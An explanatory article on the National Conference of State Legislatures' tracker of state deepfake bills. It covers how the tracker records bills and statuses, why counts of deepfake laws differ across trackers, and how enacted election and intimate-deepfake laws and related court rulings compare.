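# The National Conference of State Legislatures' tracker of state deepfake legislation

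## What the tracker is and how it records a bill

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) is a bipartisan organisation that serves US state lawmakers and their staff from offices in Denver and Washington. Its *Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Issues* (2023), slides for a Colorado task force on facial recognition, lists NCSL's work as nonpartisan policy research, training, meetings, introductions to experts, and advocacy for the states on Capitol Hill.

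Part of the research is a record of state bills on deepfakes. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered, usually with AI, to realistically depict something that did not happen. The bills mainly deal with deepfakes of candidates before an election and with intimate deepfakes, which show a real person nude or in a sexual act without their consent.

NCSL tracks state deepfake legislation in three places. The best known is the web page "Deceptive Audio or Visual Media ('Deepfakes') 2024 Legislation" (the 2024 list), which has one row per bill. The Artificial Intelligence Legislation Database (the AI database) covers all kinds of AI bills from 2025 onward and includes "Deepfake" as a topic. The page "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Elections and Campaigns" (the elections page) gives the number of states with election deepfake laws.

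According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County guide *State Legislation Databases*, NCSL's 2024 list defines deepfake technology as the use of AI on audio and video files to realistically alter what a person says and does. The states' terms vary much more. Kuckuk (2025), presenting for NCSL to Vermont lawmakers, listed five: synthetic media, materially deceptive media, doctored media, fabricated media and deepfake. Some of the laws do not mention AI at all. According to a Montana Legislature paper that draws on NCSL, the terms may sound alike but have different implications once a statute defines them. The title of the 2024 list has "deepfakes" in brackets and quotation marks, presumably so that the list can cover bills that use any of these terms.

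### Which editions exist

The "2024" in the title suggests a yearly series. The evidence for one is thin.

NCSL was following deepfake bills before 2024. Its Colorado slides of December 2023 include a map of that year's deepfake bills and another of the deepfake laws already in force. The same maps appear in NCSL's *State Legislation Update* (2024), which Heather Morton, the NCSL director responsible for technology policy, presented on 12 January 2024. That presentation ends with a list of NCSL's web resources, which includes pages on AI, cybersecurity and consumer privacy bills for 2023, plus the elections page, but no deepfake page.

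Four months later, on 17 May, NCSL's *State Legislative Update* (2024) gives the web address of the 2024 deepfake list. NCSL therefore most likely first published the page between those two dates, though a slide of links may leave out existing pages.

No edition under the same title has surfaced for any other year. The May slides point to one page for 2019 to 2022 and another for 2023, but both cover AI legislation in general. The deepfake tracker that does go back to 2019 belongs to Ballotpedia (2024), an online encyclopedia of US politics. Anyone who writes of "NCSL's annual deepfake tracker since 2019" has probably mixed up two or three of these sources.

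### What a row holds

Each row of the 2024 list has five fields: the state or territory, the bill number, a title, a status and a summary. *Deceptive Audio or Visual Media (“Deepfakes”) 2024 Legislation*, a copy of the rows credited to the news site Common Dreams and dated June 2025, lists Colorado's H 1147 with the title "Candidate Election Deepfake Disclosures", the status "Enacted", and a one-sentence summary saying that the bill requires disclosure and lets candidates sue. States and territories with no bills also get a row, and those for Arkansas and Guam are marked "None". The copy lacks NCSL's introduction and stops before the end of the alphabet, so it cannot be used to count bills nationally.

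The tracker's rows cover much more than the definition at the top of the page. The California rows include a bill on digital replicas of dead performers (A 1836) and one on watermarks for AI-generated material (A 3050). The Hawaii rows include two on media literacy in schools and two resolutions urging Congress to act.

Titles and summaries are also a poor guide to why the tracker includes a bill. Illinois H 4623 is titled "Vehicle Code", and its summary begins with school bus permits. Only the phrase "obscene depiction of a purported child" hints at a connection to deepfakes. The summary of Indiana H 1047, an enacted bill, is entirely about time limits for suing certain organisations over child sexual abuse. Presumably these bills have many parts and the summaries left out the relevant ones. Someone sorting the bills into "election" and "sexual" categories will have to guess at some of them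 or read the full text.

### What the status labels mean

Understanding the status field requires some knowledge of how a state makes law. A member or committee introduces a bill, which usually goes to a committee that can send it to the full chamber or take no action. If the chamber passes the bill, the other chamber repeats the process, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. A bill that passes the legislature goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it.

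Idaho's H 664, an election deepfake bill, went from introduction to signing in under a month. According to the Idaho Legislature's official history, *Electioneering Communications*, the House introduced the bill on 27 February 2024 and passed it 61–8 on 7 March. The Senate passed it 23–11 on 18 March. It reached the governor on 21 March, and he signed it on 25 March. In NCSL's terms, the bill was "Pending" until 21 March, "To Governor" until 25 March, and "Enacted" from then on.

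"Enacted" means a bill has been signed, even if it has not yet taken effect. H 664 took effect at once, but H 575, an Idaho bill on intimate deepfakes, was signed in March and took effect in July, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Disclosing Explicit Synthetic Media*. Arizona's S 1336, also on intimate deepfakes, is listed as "Vetoed".

NCSL labels dead bills either "Failed" or "Failed - Adjourned". The second label evidently means that the session ended with the bill unfinished. Idaho's H 426, for example, died without being voted down. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 426* (2024) shows the bill on the House calendar, one step from a final vote, at the end of January. The House put the vote off day after day and on 5 February sent the bill back to committee, where the entries stop. BillTrack50's *ID H0426* (2024), a page from a commercial bill-tracking service, marks it dead on 12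 April. Plain "Failed" seems to cover bills that died some other way, such as by a vote or a missed deadline, but the distinction is not reliable enough to base an argument on. Kansas had a House bill and a Senate bill with the same summary, and NCSL labels the House bill "Failed" and the Senate bill "Failed - Adjourned".

A state with a two-year session can carry a bill over from the first year into the second. In its December 2023 slides, NCSL used Illinois HB 3285, on disclosure and watermarks for AI images, as an example of current legislation. The 2024 list includes the same bill as "Pending". Adding a 2023 count to a 2024 count therefore counts it twice. Several other Illinois bills on the list, such as H 299 and S 1392, have low numbers, which suggests they were also carried over.

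A bill's listed status can also be out of date. The Common Dreams copy is dated June 2025 but still lists two California bills and two Delaware bills as awaiting action by their governors. Governors don't have that long to act, so the statuses must be older, most likely from the autumn of 2024. A count of the copy's "Enacted" rows would miss any bills the governors signed after that.

### Idaho: eight rows and three proposals

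Idaho has eight rows on the 2024 list. NCSL marks three of them "Enacted" (H 465, H 575 and H 664) and the other five "Failed - Adjourned". Going by these labels alone, Idaho lawmakers appear to have rejected most of the proposals before them.

The bill texts give a different picture.

| Proposal | Bill | Introduced in 2024 | Status | Change from the version before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | H 407 | 18 January | Failed - Adjourned | First version |
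| | H 426 | 25 January | Failed - Adjourned | Looser rule on the size of the notice; earlier start date |
| | H 565 | 14 February | Failed - Adjourned | Still images out; longer period before primaries |
| | H 664 | 27 February | Enacted | Longer period out |
| Intimate deepfakes | H 391 | 12 January | Failed - Adjourned | First version |
| | H 575 | 15 February | Enacted | Consent test and exemptions added |
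| Sexual images of children | H 382 | By 11 January | Failed - Adjourned | First version |
| | H 465 | 2 February | Enacted | New offence added; longer sentences out |

The election proposal is the clearest case, because all four bills create the same section of state law, numbered 67-6628A, and call it the "Freedom From AI-Rigged (FAIR) Elections Act". One of them, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 407* (2024), would have let a candidate sue over a deepfake in campaign material and given the maker a defence if the material carried a notice of manipulation.

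The bills differ on the sort of details that come up in committee. H 407 would have required the notice to be at least as large as the largest other text on screen, while the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 426* (2024) would have required only that it be prominent and easy to read. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 565* (2024) then removed still images, so that it covered only audio and video, and made the content's creator liable instead of the message's sponsor. It also extended the period before a primary in which the rules on campaign communications apply from 30 days to 60. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *Idaho HB 664 (Freedom From AI-Rigged Elections Act)* (2024), uses H 565's wording on deepfakes but keeps the period at 30 days.

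People following the session saw one bill in several drafts. *H664* (Almon, 2024), a running account on the Idaho political news site Gem State Chronicle, lists all four numbers on one page and says the bill had "gone through several revisions". Its entry for 5 February reports that H 426 went back to committee because, as the House majority leader told the chamber, a replacement was coming. *House Bill 664* (Miller, 2024), a bill rating for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which opposed the measure, also lists the other three as related. The sponsors introduced a new draft under a new number instead of amending the old bill, which stayed on record as dead.

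The Idaho Legislature's proposal on intimate deepfakes had two versions, *House Bill No. 391* (2024) and *House Bill No. 575* (2024). Both create a crime of disclosing explicit synthetic media, in the same new section, 18-6606, with the same penalties. H 391 required an intent to harass, humiliate or the like, or a threat made for gain. H 575 kept both grounds and added a third, that the person knew or should have known that the victim did not consent and would suffer substantial distress. It also added exemptions, such as for reporting a crime. H 391 never left committee, according to LegiScan's *ID H0391* (2024), while H 575 passed both chambers with no votes against.

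Pairing H 382 with H 465 takes more judgement. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 382* (2024) and *House Bill No. 465* (2024) amend the same four sections of Idaho law, and both extend the ban on sexual images of children to images altered to show an identifiable child. But H 382 also added computer-generated images that look like a real child to the existing crime, whereas H 465 made AI-generated images a separate crime with a lower maximum sentence and a requirement that the image be legally obscene. H 465 also dropped the extra prison time that H 382 set for large collections. The *Statement of Purpose* for H 465 slightly favours treating the bills as a single proposal. It says that the bill sets minimum and maximum prison terms, but H 465 as introduced sets no minimum for these crimes. H 382 did, so the mention of minimum terms looks like a leftover from the earlier draft.

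Brown (2024), reporting mid-session for Idaho's public broadcaster, sorted the AI bills into the same three subjects. If each subject counts as one proposal, all 3 proposals became law, although only 3 of the 8 bills (38%) passed. Both figures are correct, but a reader who wants to know how willing Idaho was to legislate on deepfakes needs the figure for proposals, and the 2024 list gives only the one for bills.

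States other than Idaho also have several rows for similar bills. Iowa has four on altered sexual images of minors, with nearly identical summaries, and NCSL marks three as dead and one as enacted. In Florida, S 850, on disclaimers for AI in political advertising, failed, but H 919, on the same subject, became law. California's A 1831 and S 1381 both extend the child pornography law to AI-generated material, and both reached the governor. A pair like this can also put two enacted rows on the list for what is close to one change in the law.

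NCSL has good reasons to give each bill number its own row. Anyone can check a bill number, and a legislative aide who wants the text of H 426 needs a row for H 426. Grouping bills into proposals would require reading them and making judgments on which careful readers might differ, as with H 465. But the bill count measures documents rather than proposals. In a state that renumbers its drafts, a sponsor who revises a bill in response to criticism will raise the failure rate, because the replaced draft counts as a failed bill.

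### The AI database and the break after 2024

NCSL records bills from 2025 onward in its AI database, which it updates monthly. The database includes all introduced bills, so a dead first draft still gets its own entry and the Idaho problem remains. The 2024 list put everything on one page, while the AI database has separate topics for "Deepfake", "Elections" and "Child Pornography".

Idaho's three proposals would match those three topics almost exactly, with one about elections, one about intimate deepfakes of anyone, and one about children. If the database had covered 2024, a search on "Deepfake" alone might have found all eight Idaho bills or only two, depending on whether NCSL gave each bill one topic or several. Someone who compares the 2025 "Deepfake" total with the 2024 list could therefore mistake a change in how NCSL categorizes bills for a fall in legislation. Adding the three topics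 together could overstate the amount of legislation, because a bill with two topics would count twice and "Elections" can include AI bills unrelated to deepfakes.

The older general AI pages do not fill the gap either. The topics NCSL used for 2023 AI bills, listed in its January 2024 slides, include "Elections" but not "Deepfake", so there was no obvious topic for intimate deepfakes.

To match the 2024 list most closely, a reader would combine all three topics, remove repeats by state and bill number, and read the remaining bills. This method would probably still miss some bills. The 2024 list included bills on media literacy classes and performers' contracts, which could well be under other topics in an AI database. It also included bills whose summaries never mention AI, such as the one Iowa enacted on altered images of minors, and these may not be in an AI database at all.

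## How many bills and laws the counts show, and why they differ

NCSL rarely totals the entries in its tracker. The slides it presented in May 2024 include a map of that year's deepfake bills but no total. The exception is election law, where NCSL has stated several times how many states have acted. Most other figures come from people who counted NCSL's entries or built their own trackers.

Some figures count individual bills introduced or enacted, and others count states with at least one law of a given kind. California had had an election deepfake law since 2019, so when it enacted three more in September 2024, the count of bills rose by three and the count of states did not change.

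### NCSL's figures

The election series starts with NCSL's January 2024 slides, which list six states: California, Texas and Wisconsin from before 2023, and Michigan, Minnesota and Washington from 2023. NCSL put the number at "at least 19" in an October 2024 release, and Kuckuk gave Vermont lawmakers a figure of 23 in April 2025.

The June 2026 count is 31 states. In Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver says that 28 of them allow deepfakes that carry a notice of manipulation, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even with a notice. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026), published on the day of the midterms, also gives the number as 31.

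The one widely quotable total for deepfake laws of every kind is second-hand. *With Congress stalled, state legislators have taken real action on AI deepfakes* (2024) attributes to NCSL a count of 57 laws in 28 states over the 2023 and 2024 sessions. No NCSL publication with that total has been found. The table shows it alongside a hand count from the Common Dreams copy of the 2024 list. That copy ends partway through Tennessee.

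| Date | What it covers | Bill count | State count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2024 | Election deepfake laws | Not given | 6 | NCSL |
| 12 January 2024 | Deepfake laws with civil or criminal penalties | Not given | 11 | NCSL |
| Autumn 2024 | The 2024 list, Alabama to part of Tennessee | About 270 introduced, 43 of them enacted | 24 with an enacted bill | Tally of the Common Dreams copy |
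| 15 October 2024 | Laws on AI in elections | Not given | At least 19 | NCSL |
| 22 October 2024 | All deepfake laws, 2023 and 2024 sessions | 57 enacted | 28 | *With Congress stalled, state legislators have taken real action on AI deepfakes* |
| 16 April 2025 | Election deepfake laws | Not given | 23 | Kuckuk |
| June 2026 | Election deepfake laws | Not given | 31 | Kansas Press Association |

No NCSL count of states with intimate deepfake laws has turned up. The closest figure is 11, from a January 2024 slide on penalties. That slide doesn't mention sexual images, but eight of its 11 states, including Georgia and Virginia, are missing from NCSL's election slide in the same presentation. Michigan and Washington, which did have election laws, are missing from the penalties slide. The figure therefore seems to count mostly intimate deepfake laws, but it is too uncertain to use in a time series.

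### The other trackers

Ballotpedia counts deepfake laws of every kind enacted since 2019 and reports on them each July. Its *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) covers the period up to 10 July 2025, and *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026) gives the next year's figures.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, lists individual bills on two pages. Its *Tracker* for election deepfakes is current to June 2026, and its *Tracker* for intimate deepfakes is current to October 2025. For each, the table below gives the number of states with at least one bill marked as enacted.

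MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation for clients, gives full-year totals in *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*.

Two groups counted election bills in 2024. Voting Rights Lab's *New State Legislative Efforts to Stem the Tide of AI-Generated Election Disinformation* (2024) covers bills on AI and election disinformation. Larry Norden's analysis for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, covers deepfakes "and other deceptive media meant to fool voters", according to *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes*. The only academic count is in Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo's *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (2025).

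| Source | Date or period | What it covers | Bill count | State count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo | 2019 to 2024 | All deepfake bills | 319 proposed | 48 with a bill introduced or enacted |
| Voting Rights Lab | June 2024 | AI election disinformation | 118 tracked | 42 with a bill |
| Brennan Center, in *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes* | 2024 | Deceptive election media | 151 introduced | Not given |
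| Ballotpedia | 10 July 2025 | All deepfake laws | 64 enacted in 2025, 174 since 2019 | 28 election, 45 sexual |
| MultiState | 2025 | All deepfake bills | 301 introduced, 68 enacted | Not given |
| Public Citizen | 20 October 2025 | Intimate deepfakes | Not given | 46 |
| Public Citizen | 15 June 2026 | Election deepfakes | Not given | 33, or 31 without Massachusetts and Hawaii |
| Ryan | 30 July 2026 | All deepfake laws | 58 enacted in 2026 | 49 any kind, 33 election, 48 sexual |

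Two of the figures are 48 states, but they count different things. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo's figure is the number of states that had at least introduced a deepfake bill of some kind by 2024. Ryan's is the number that had a law on sexual deepfakes by July 2026.

The counts of states with election deepfake laws barely differ. Public Citizen dates its entries, so its total can be rebuilt for any month. The rebuilt totals are 19 states just before Delaware's law of October 2024, 23 in April 2025 and 31 in June 2026, all matching NCSL's. The lists of states could still differ, but three matching totals are unlikely to be a coincidence. The R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 20 states in November 2024, which also fits because Delaware's law raised the total from 19 to 20.

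The later matches depend on excluding laws that are no longer in effect. Massachusetts enacted an election deepfake law on 20 November 2024 that included its own repeal on 1 February 2025, according to a footnote in Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. A court struck down Hawaii's law. Ryan's count of 33 includes every state that has ever enacted such a law, and Ryan notes that the Massachusetts and Hawaii laws are no longer in effect. Excluding them leaves 31, which is also Ballotpedia's count.

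*As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) still doesn't match the other counts. It reported in August 2026 that 29 states other than Massachusetts had AI ad rules, two fewer than NCSL counted in June. "Ad rules" may be a narrower category than election deepfake laws. Massachusetts can't explain the difference, since NCSL evidently doesn't count it either.

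The bill counts are much further apart.

### Bills that count twice

Michigan's H 5141 requires political ads made with AI to carry a statement, and NCSL's 2024 list marks it "Enacted". But NCSL's slides had already named Michigan as a state that enacted an election deepfake law in 2023, and Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024) dates both of Michigan's statutes to that year. H 5141 was presumably carried over from 2023, like the older Illinois bills on the list, so it could also be counted twice. The list doesn't reliably include carryover laws, because it omits H 5144, which Public Citizen records as Michigan's deepfake law of November 2023.

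Removing repeated bill numbers solves only part of this. A New Jersey bill introduced in May 2023 as A 5511 was reintroduced as A 2819, and the 2024 list has it under the new number. NCSL gives another New Jersey bill, A 2818, and its Senate companion, S 2543, a row each, while Public Citizen puts them on one line. Idaho's election bill was redrafted, and the Montana table wrongly lists the state's law as HB 426, a draft that died, instead of H 664.

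Carryover may also explain the total of 57. That figure more likely covers the 2024 list alone than both years, with the mention of 2023 referring to bills carried over from that year. The Common Dreams copy has 43 enacted bills in 24 states before it breaks off. Five more laws bring the count to 48 in 27 states: two Delaware bills and one California bill that governors later signed, and the election laws that Utah and Wisconsin, both listed after the break, enacted in March 2024. That count includes no laws added from 2023 except Michigan's, and Virginia, Washington and several other states are still unexamined, so a total for both years should be well above 57.

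Ballotpedia says its 2025 figures cover bills "introduced in or carried over to" that year's sessions. Its breakdown by sponsor (141 Democratic, 106 bipartisan and 88 Republican) adds up to 335 bills by 10 July, while MultiState counted 301 bills introduced in the whole of 2025. Carried-over bills could account for the difference, though the two organizations may also define a deepfake bill differently.

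### Counts that stop on different days

The Common Dreams copy still lists two Delaware bills as awaiting the governor: H 353, which creates civil and criminal remedies for intimate deepfakes, and an election bill. Both became law, but a count of the copy's enacted rows shows no deepfake laws for Delaware. The copy dates from 17 September 2024 or later, because it marks California's A 2839 as enacted and the governor signed that bill that day.

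The enactment date of H 353 is uncertain. The October 2024 article that reported NCSL's tally dates the enactment to that month, but *Explicit Images*, a list of laws kept by the law school of Washington University in St. Louis, gives 7 August. If August is right, NCSL's status for the bill was more than a month out of date.

Mid-year totals are even easier to misread. Ballotpedia counted 52 laws by 10 July 2024 and 64 by the same date in 2025, a rise of 23%. It also calculated that 82% of the 174 laws since 2019, or about 143, dated from 2024 or 2025. Subtracting the 64 from 2025 leaves about 79 for all of 2024. Comparing that full-year figure with the unfinished 2025 total would suggest a fall, even though states were enacting laws faster than a year earlier.

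A count can also be out of date because an update missed part of the page. Ballotpedia's July 2025 report lists 33 states with laws on both sexual images of children and intimate images of adults. Its policy page lists only 18 such states as of January 2026, alongside a higher total for states with any law on sexual deepfakes. The figure of 18 is most likely left over from an earlier version of the page.

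### What the 2024 list takes in

Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo found 319 deepfake bills over six years. NCSL's list has about 270 rows for 2024 alone, not counting eight states and part of Tennessee. Even allowing for a surge in 2024, the two counts can't be based on the same definition.

NCSL's count is broader. Of the 43 enacted bills in the copy, six concern neither elections nor sexual images. Five deal with rights in a person's voice or likeness, including Tennessee's H 2091, which makes a person's voice a form of property. The sixth, New Hampshire's H 1688, restricts how state agencies use AI. The bills that did not pass include three Florida bills on defamation, and the summary of one, S 1780, covers anonymous sources and public figures but doesn't mention AI. The list also includes resolutions, which don't create offences or rights to sue. One of them, Pennsylvania's HR 170, is only a request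 for a study of AI.

The breadth of NCSL's list matters most when someone uses it to count states. Louisiana's S 488, enacted in 2024, bans certain false statements by candidates and political committees. Maryland's H 333, also enacted in 2024, sets up a website where people can report election misinformation. Neither is an election deepfake law by Public Citizen's standard, and Public Citizen's tracker has no enacted law for either state until 2026. A count based on the enacted election rows in NCSL's list would therefore include both states two years earlier than one based on Public Citizen's tracker.

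The obvious remedy is to strike out the rows that look irrelevant, but the summaries make that risky. New York's A 8808 has the title "Transportation and Economic Development Budget" and a summary to match. Public Citizen shows why it is there: Part MM of the budget has a subpart on intimate deepfakes, and the election tracker lists the next subpart as an election deepfake law. One dull row on NCSL's list therefore stands for two deepfake laws. (It also appears on both of Public Citizen's trackers, as do New Hampshire's HB 1432 and Arizona's HB 2394, so adding those trackers together counts some bills twice.)

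Indiana's H 1047, whose summary is about time limits for lawsuits, is another deepfake law. WashU Law lists it as an amendment to the state's law on distributing intimate images, and Public Citizen lists it as enacted and covering people of all ages. The summary of New York's pending Fashion Workers Act, A 5631, only repeats the title, so excluding the bill without reading it would be a mistake.

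### Old laws and the Wisconsin case

In January 2024, NCSL counted six states with election deepfake laws, one more than Bloomberg Law and Public Citizen. Bloomberg Law's *More States to Push Laws Banning AI Election Deepfakes in 2024* named five and listed Wisconsin among the states with bills still pending. Public Citizen's tracker has the same five.

Wisconsin enacted its AI law, A.B. 664, in March 2024, but NCSL's slides from two months earlier had already listed the state under "Prior to 2023". The law requires the label "Contains content generated by AI" on campaign audio and video. When it passed, StateScoop's *Wisconsin requires labeling of AI-generated materials in campaign ads* described Wisconsin as joining the other five states.

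The explanation is almost certainly a Wisconsin statute from 1973. A Montana Legislature staff memo of May 2024 lists five states that enacted laws on AI in elections between 2019 and 2023. It adds that Wisconsin's 1973 ban on false representations of a candidate or referendum "could be applied to this topic". The Montana table of July 2024 lists Wisconsin twice, once for 1973 and once for A.B. 664.

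Five, which leaves out Wisconsin's 1973 law, is the better starting figure for a series meant to show how legislatures responded to AI. The law could arguably be counted, because a fake video of a candidate is a false representation and a prosecutor wouldn't need the word "deepfake" to bring a charge. But any other state with a general law against election lies would then have an equal claim, and NCSL's slides named only Wisconsin. The choice stopped affecting the total in March 2024, when Wisconsin qualified either way. NCSL also seems to have changed the date it gives for Wisconsin, since the map in Kuckuk's presentation has no category for 1973. The map's earliest category is 2018, which is probably a mistake for 2019, the year of the first California and Texas laws.

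Sexual images raise the same problem on a larger scale. In 1996 Congress extended the federal definition of child pornography to computer-generated images, and states have passed similar laws since the 1990s. To keep these older laws out of its total, Ballotpedia includes bills with such language only if lawmakers introduced them in 2019 or later. A state with an adequate law from 1998 therefore counts as having none until it passes another, so part of the growth in Ballotpedia's series may be states updating laws that already covered some of the same images.

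### Where the counts agree

In every count, the surge begins in 2024. Public Citizen's tracker lists five states with election deepfake laws before that year, 16 more in 2024, seven in 2025 and five in the first half of 2026. The pace was fastest in the spring of 2024. A Public Citizen release from that May, reposted by RNA News as *15 states enact laws to regulate AI deepfakes in elections*, counted ten new states in four months. NCSL's count more than tripled between January and October. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo also found a surge in 2024 in a much smaller set of bills, and Ryan dates 87% of all deepfake laws to 2024 or later.

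Since then the pace has levelled off without collapsing. Ballotpedia's July totals for the last three years are 52, 64 and 58.

The trackers also agree that more states have laws on sexual deepfakes than on election deepfakes. Ballotpedia counted 32 states with a law on sexual deepfakes and 21 with one on political deepfakes in January 2025, and 48 and 33 by July 2026. Only Ohio and New Mexico have no law on sexual deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). New Mexico has a law on election deepfakes, so Ohio is the only state with neither.

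The figure of 48 includes states that protect only children. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* counts only states that have made nonconsensual explicit deepfakes a crime, and puts them at "over half" of states. By that count, intimate deepfake laws might not be more common than election deepfake laws, but it leaves out states where victims can only sue. Excluding states that protect only children makes little difference. Of the 46 states with an enacted law on Public Citizen's intimate deepfake tracker in October 2025, only Mississippi and West Virginia had no law covering adults. The remaining 44 is still well above the 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026.

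## What the enacted laws require and how they have fared

NCSL counts each state with an election deepfake law once, whether the law requires a notice on an ad or allows a five-year prison sentence. A state stays in the total after a court blocks its law.

### Disclosure laws and prohibition laws

Of the 31 states NCSL listed in June 2026, 28 had disclosure laws, which allow deepfakes that carry a notice of manipulation, and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) had prohibition laws, which ban certain deepfakes even with a notice. The proportions have barely changed since November 2024, when the R Street Institute counted 20 states, 18 of them with disclosure laws.

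Some disclosure laws are bans with an exception for labelled media. Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 banned the reckless distribution of deceptive election media unless it carried a disclaimer, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). On a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who had altered existing footage also had to cite the original. Colorado and Utah require details such as who made the deepfake and when, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*.

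California's AB 2839 is harder to classify because it combined a disclaimer rule with a ban. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the law protected satire, broadcasters and candidates who made deepfakes of themselves if they included a disclaimer, but banned other speakers' deepfakes outright. NCSL still lists California among the 28 disclosure states, presumably because another California law requires notices.

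### Where the statutes differ

The laws differ in which media and people they cover. Idaho's covers only audio and video, while Hawaii's covered any election advertisement made with "digital technology", a term the statute didn't define. Utah's law applies to parties, political committees and others who spend campaign contributions, while Oregon's applies to anyone, according to a survey by the Wyoming Legislature (2024).

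The rules on knowledge and intent matter most to people who share a clip that someone else made. Arizona's S 1359 applies to creators who know that their work is a deceptive and fraudulent deepfake, according to the summary in the Common Dreams copy of the 2024 list. A supporter who shares the clip in good faith should not face a penalty. Hawaii's law applied to anyone who distributed such media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes. Minnesota's covers deepfakes intended to harm a candidate, according to the Montana Legislature table.

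Arizona's rule applies for 90 days before an election, and California's AB 2839 applied for 120, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hawaii's ran from February of each even-numbered year to the general election, about nine months. Minnesota's law first covered the 90 days before an election, and in 2024 the state added the 90 days before a party's nominating convention. Maryland's ban applies year-round.

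Exemptions tend to favour companies that carry other people's content. Hawaii exempted broadcasters that had no part in making the media. It also exempted online services unless they knew the content was deceptive and intended to deceive. Minnesota's law has no exception for parody, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers are challenging the law.

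Some laws let a very wide range of people sue. AB 2839 let anyone who received the content sue for damages. Hawaii's law gave that right to the person depicted and to organisations representing voters likely to be deceived. It also let candidates seek a court order if the media was merely likely to injure them.

R Street found that the most common type of law requires disclosure and sets civil penalties. Montana Legislature staff list Indiana and Oregon as examples, while New Mexico makes it a crime to distribute deceptive media without the disclaimer. Minnesota allows up to 90 days in jail for a first offence and up to five years for a second within five years. Since 2024 it has also disqualified candidates convicted under the law from holding office, a penalty the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute calls apparently unique.

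### Louisiana and Maryland

Two 2026 laws show how much the two kinds can differ. Both descriptions come from the University of Denver scholar's article on the Kansas Press Association site.

Louisiana's June 2026 law requires a clear warning on certain print, online and broadcast ads that use AI to depict a candidate falsely and that urge people to vote for or against someone. The law would allow a campaign to fabricate a video of its opponent taking a bribe and keep running it with the warning, though other laws, such as defamation law, would still apply. Viewers would learn from the warning how the video was made, but would still have to work out whether the accusation is true.

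If an ad without the warning damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters, the penalty can be a fine of up to $2,000, two years in prison or both. Local district attorneys generally decide whether to prosecute. A separate law of May 2026 covers campaign calls that imitate a public figure's voice. Callers must disclose the use of AI at the start of the call, and the state ethics board can fine them up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones.

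Louisiana's law on ads excludes candidates for federal office, so a fake video of someone running for Congress needs no warning there, even though Louisiana counts as one of the 31 states.

Maryland's law, also from May 2026, covers images, audio and video that falsely depict a person and look or sound genuine. Adding a label doesn't make them lawful. The maximum penalty is a $5,000 fine, five years in prison or both.

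But a prosecutor must prove much more in Maryland. The person must have acted knowingly or recklessly to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing someone's vote. The law separately requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, and doesn't define that harm. Misleading voters about a candidate isn't automatically enough. Without a label, the fake bribery video might therefore be legal in Maryland but would probably be a crime in Louisiana. The term "prohibition" refers to whether a label can protect the speaker, and is a poor guide to how much the law forbids.

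Maryland's law also requires the state's top election administrator to correct credibly reported misinformation about voting procedures, results or rights. The administrator can ask a court to order the misinformation removed, except from online services that host other people's posts.

### Intimate deepfakes

Older laws against sharing intimate images are poorly suited to deepfakes because they cover real pictures of a person's own body, and the body in a deepfake may be someone else's or invented. An Arizona bill on the 2024 list addresses this by covering images that realistically show another person's intimate parts and present them as the victim's.

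A legislature can address deepfakes by widening an existing crime. Indiana did this with H 1047, and California did it for sexual images of children with A 1831.

Idaho's H 575 created a new crime rather than widening an existing law. Widening a law is quicker, and it puts deepfake images under legal tests that prosecutors and courts already know. A new law lets the legislature choose different tests, such as Idaho's test of what the accused should have known. A state can also give victims a right to sue, as Delaware did with H 353.

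The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, overlaps with these laws. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty began in May 2026, after platforms had a year to set up a removal process. According to Axios, advocates complain that platforms handle removals inconsistently.

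The Act leaves much to the states. It gives victims no right to sue for damages. It criminalizes only publication and threats, so it doesn't punish someone who makes an intimate deepfake and keeps it private. It also doesn't ban the tools that make the images.

Minnesota's 2026 law lets officials fine technology companies that enable the creation of AI-generated nude images of real people, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The legislature passed it by 197 votes to one.

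### The California and Hawaii rulings

Judge John Mendez struck down two California election deepfake laws in August 2025. AB 2655 would have required social media platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, rests on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Axios attributes the California defeat to the First Amendment, but that was the basis only for the ruling against the other law, AB 2839.

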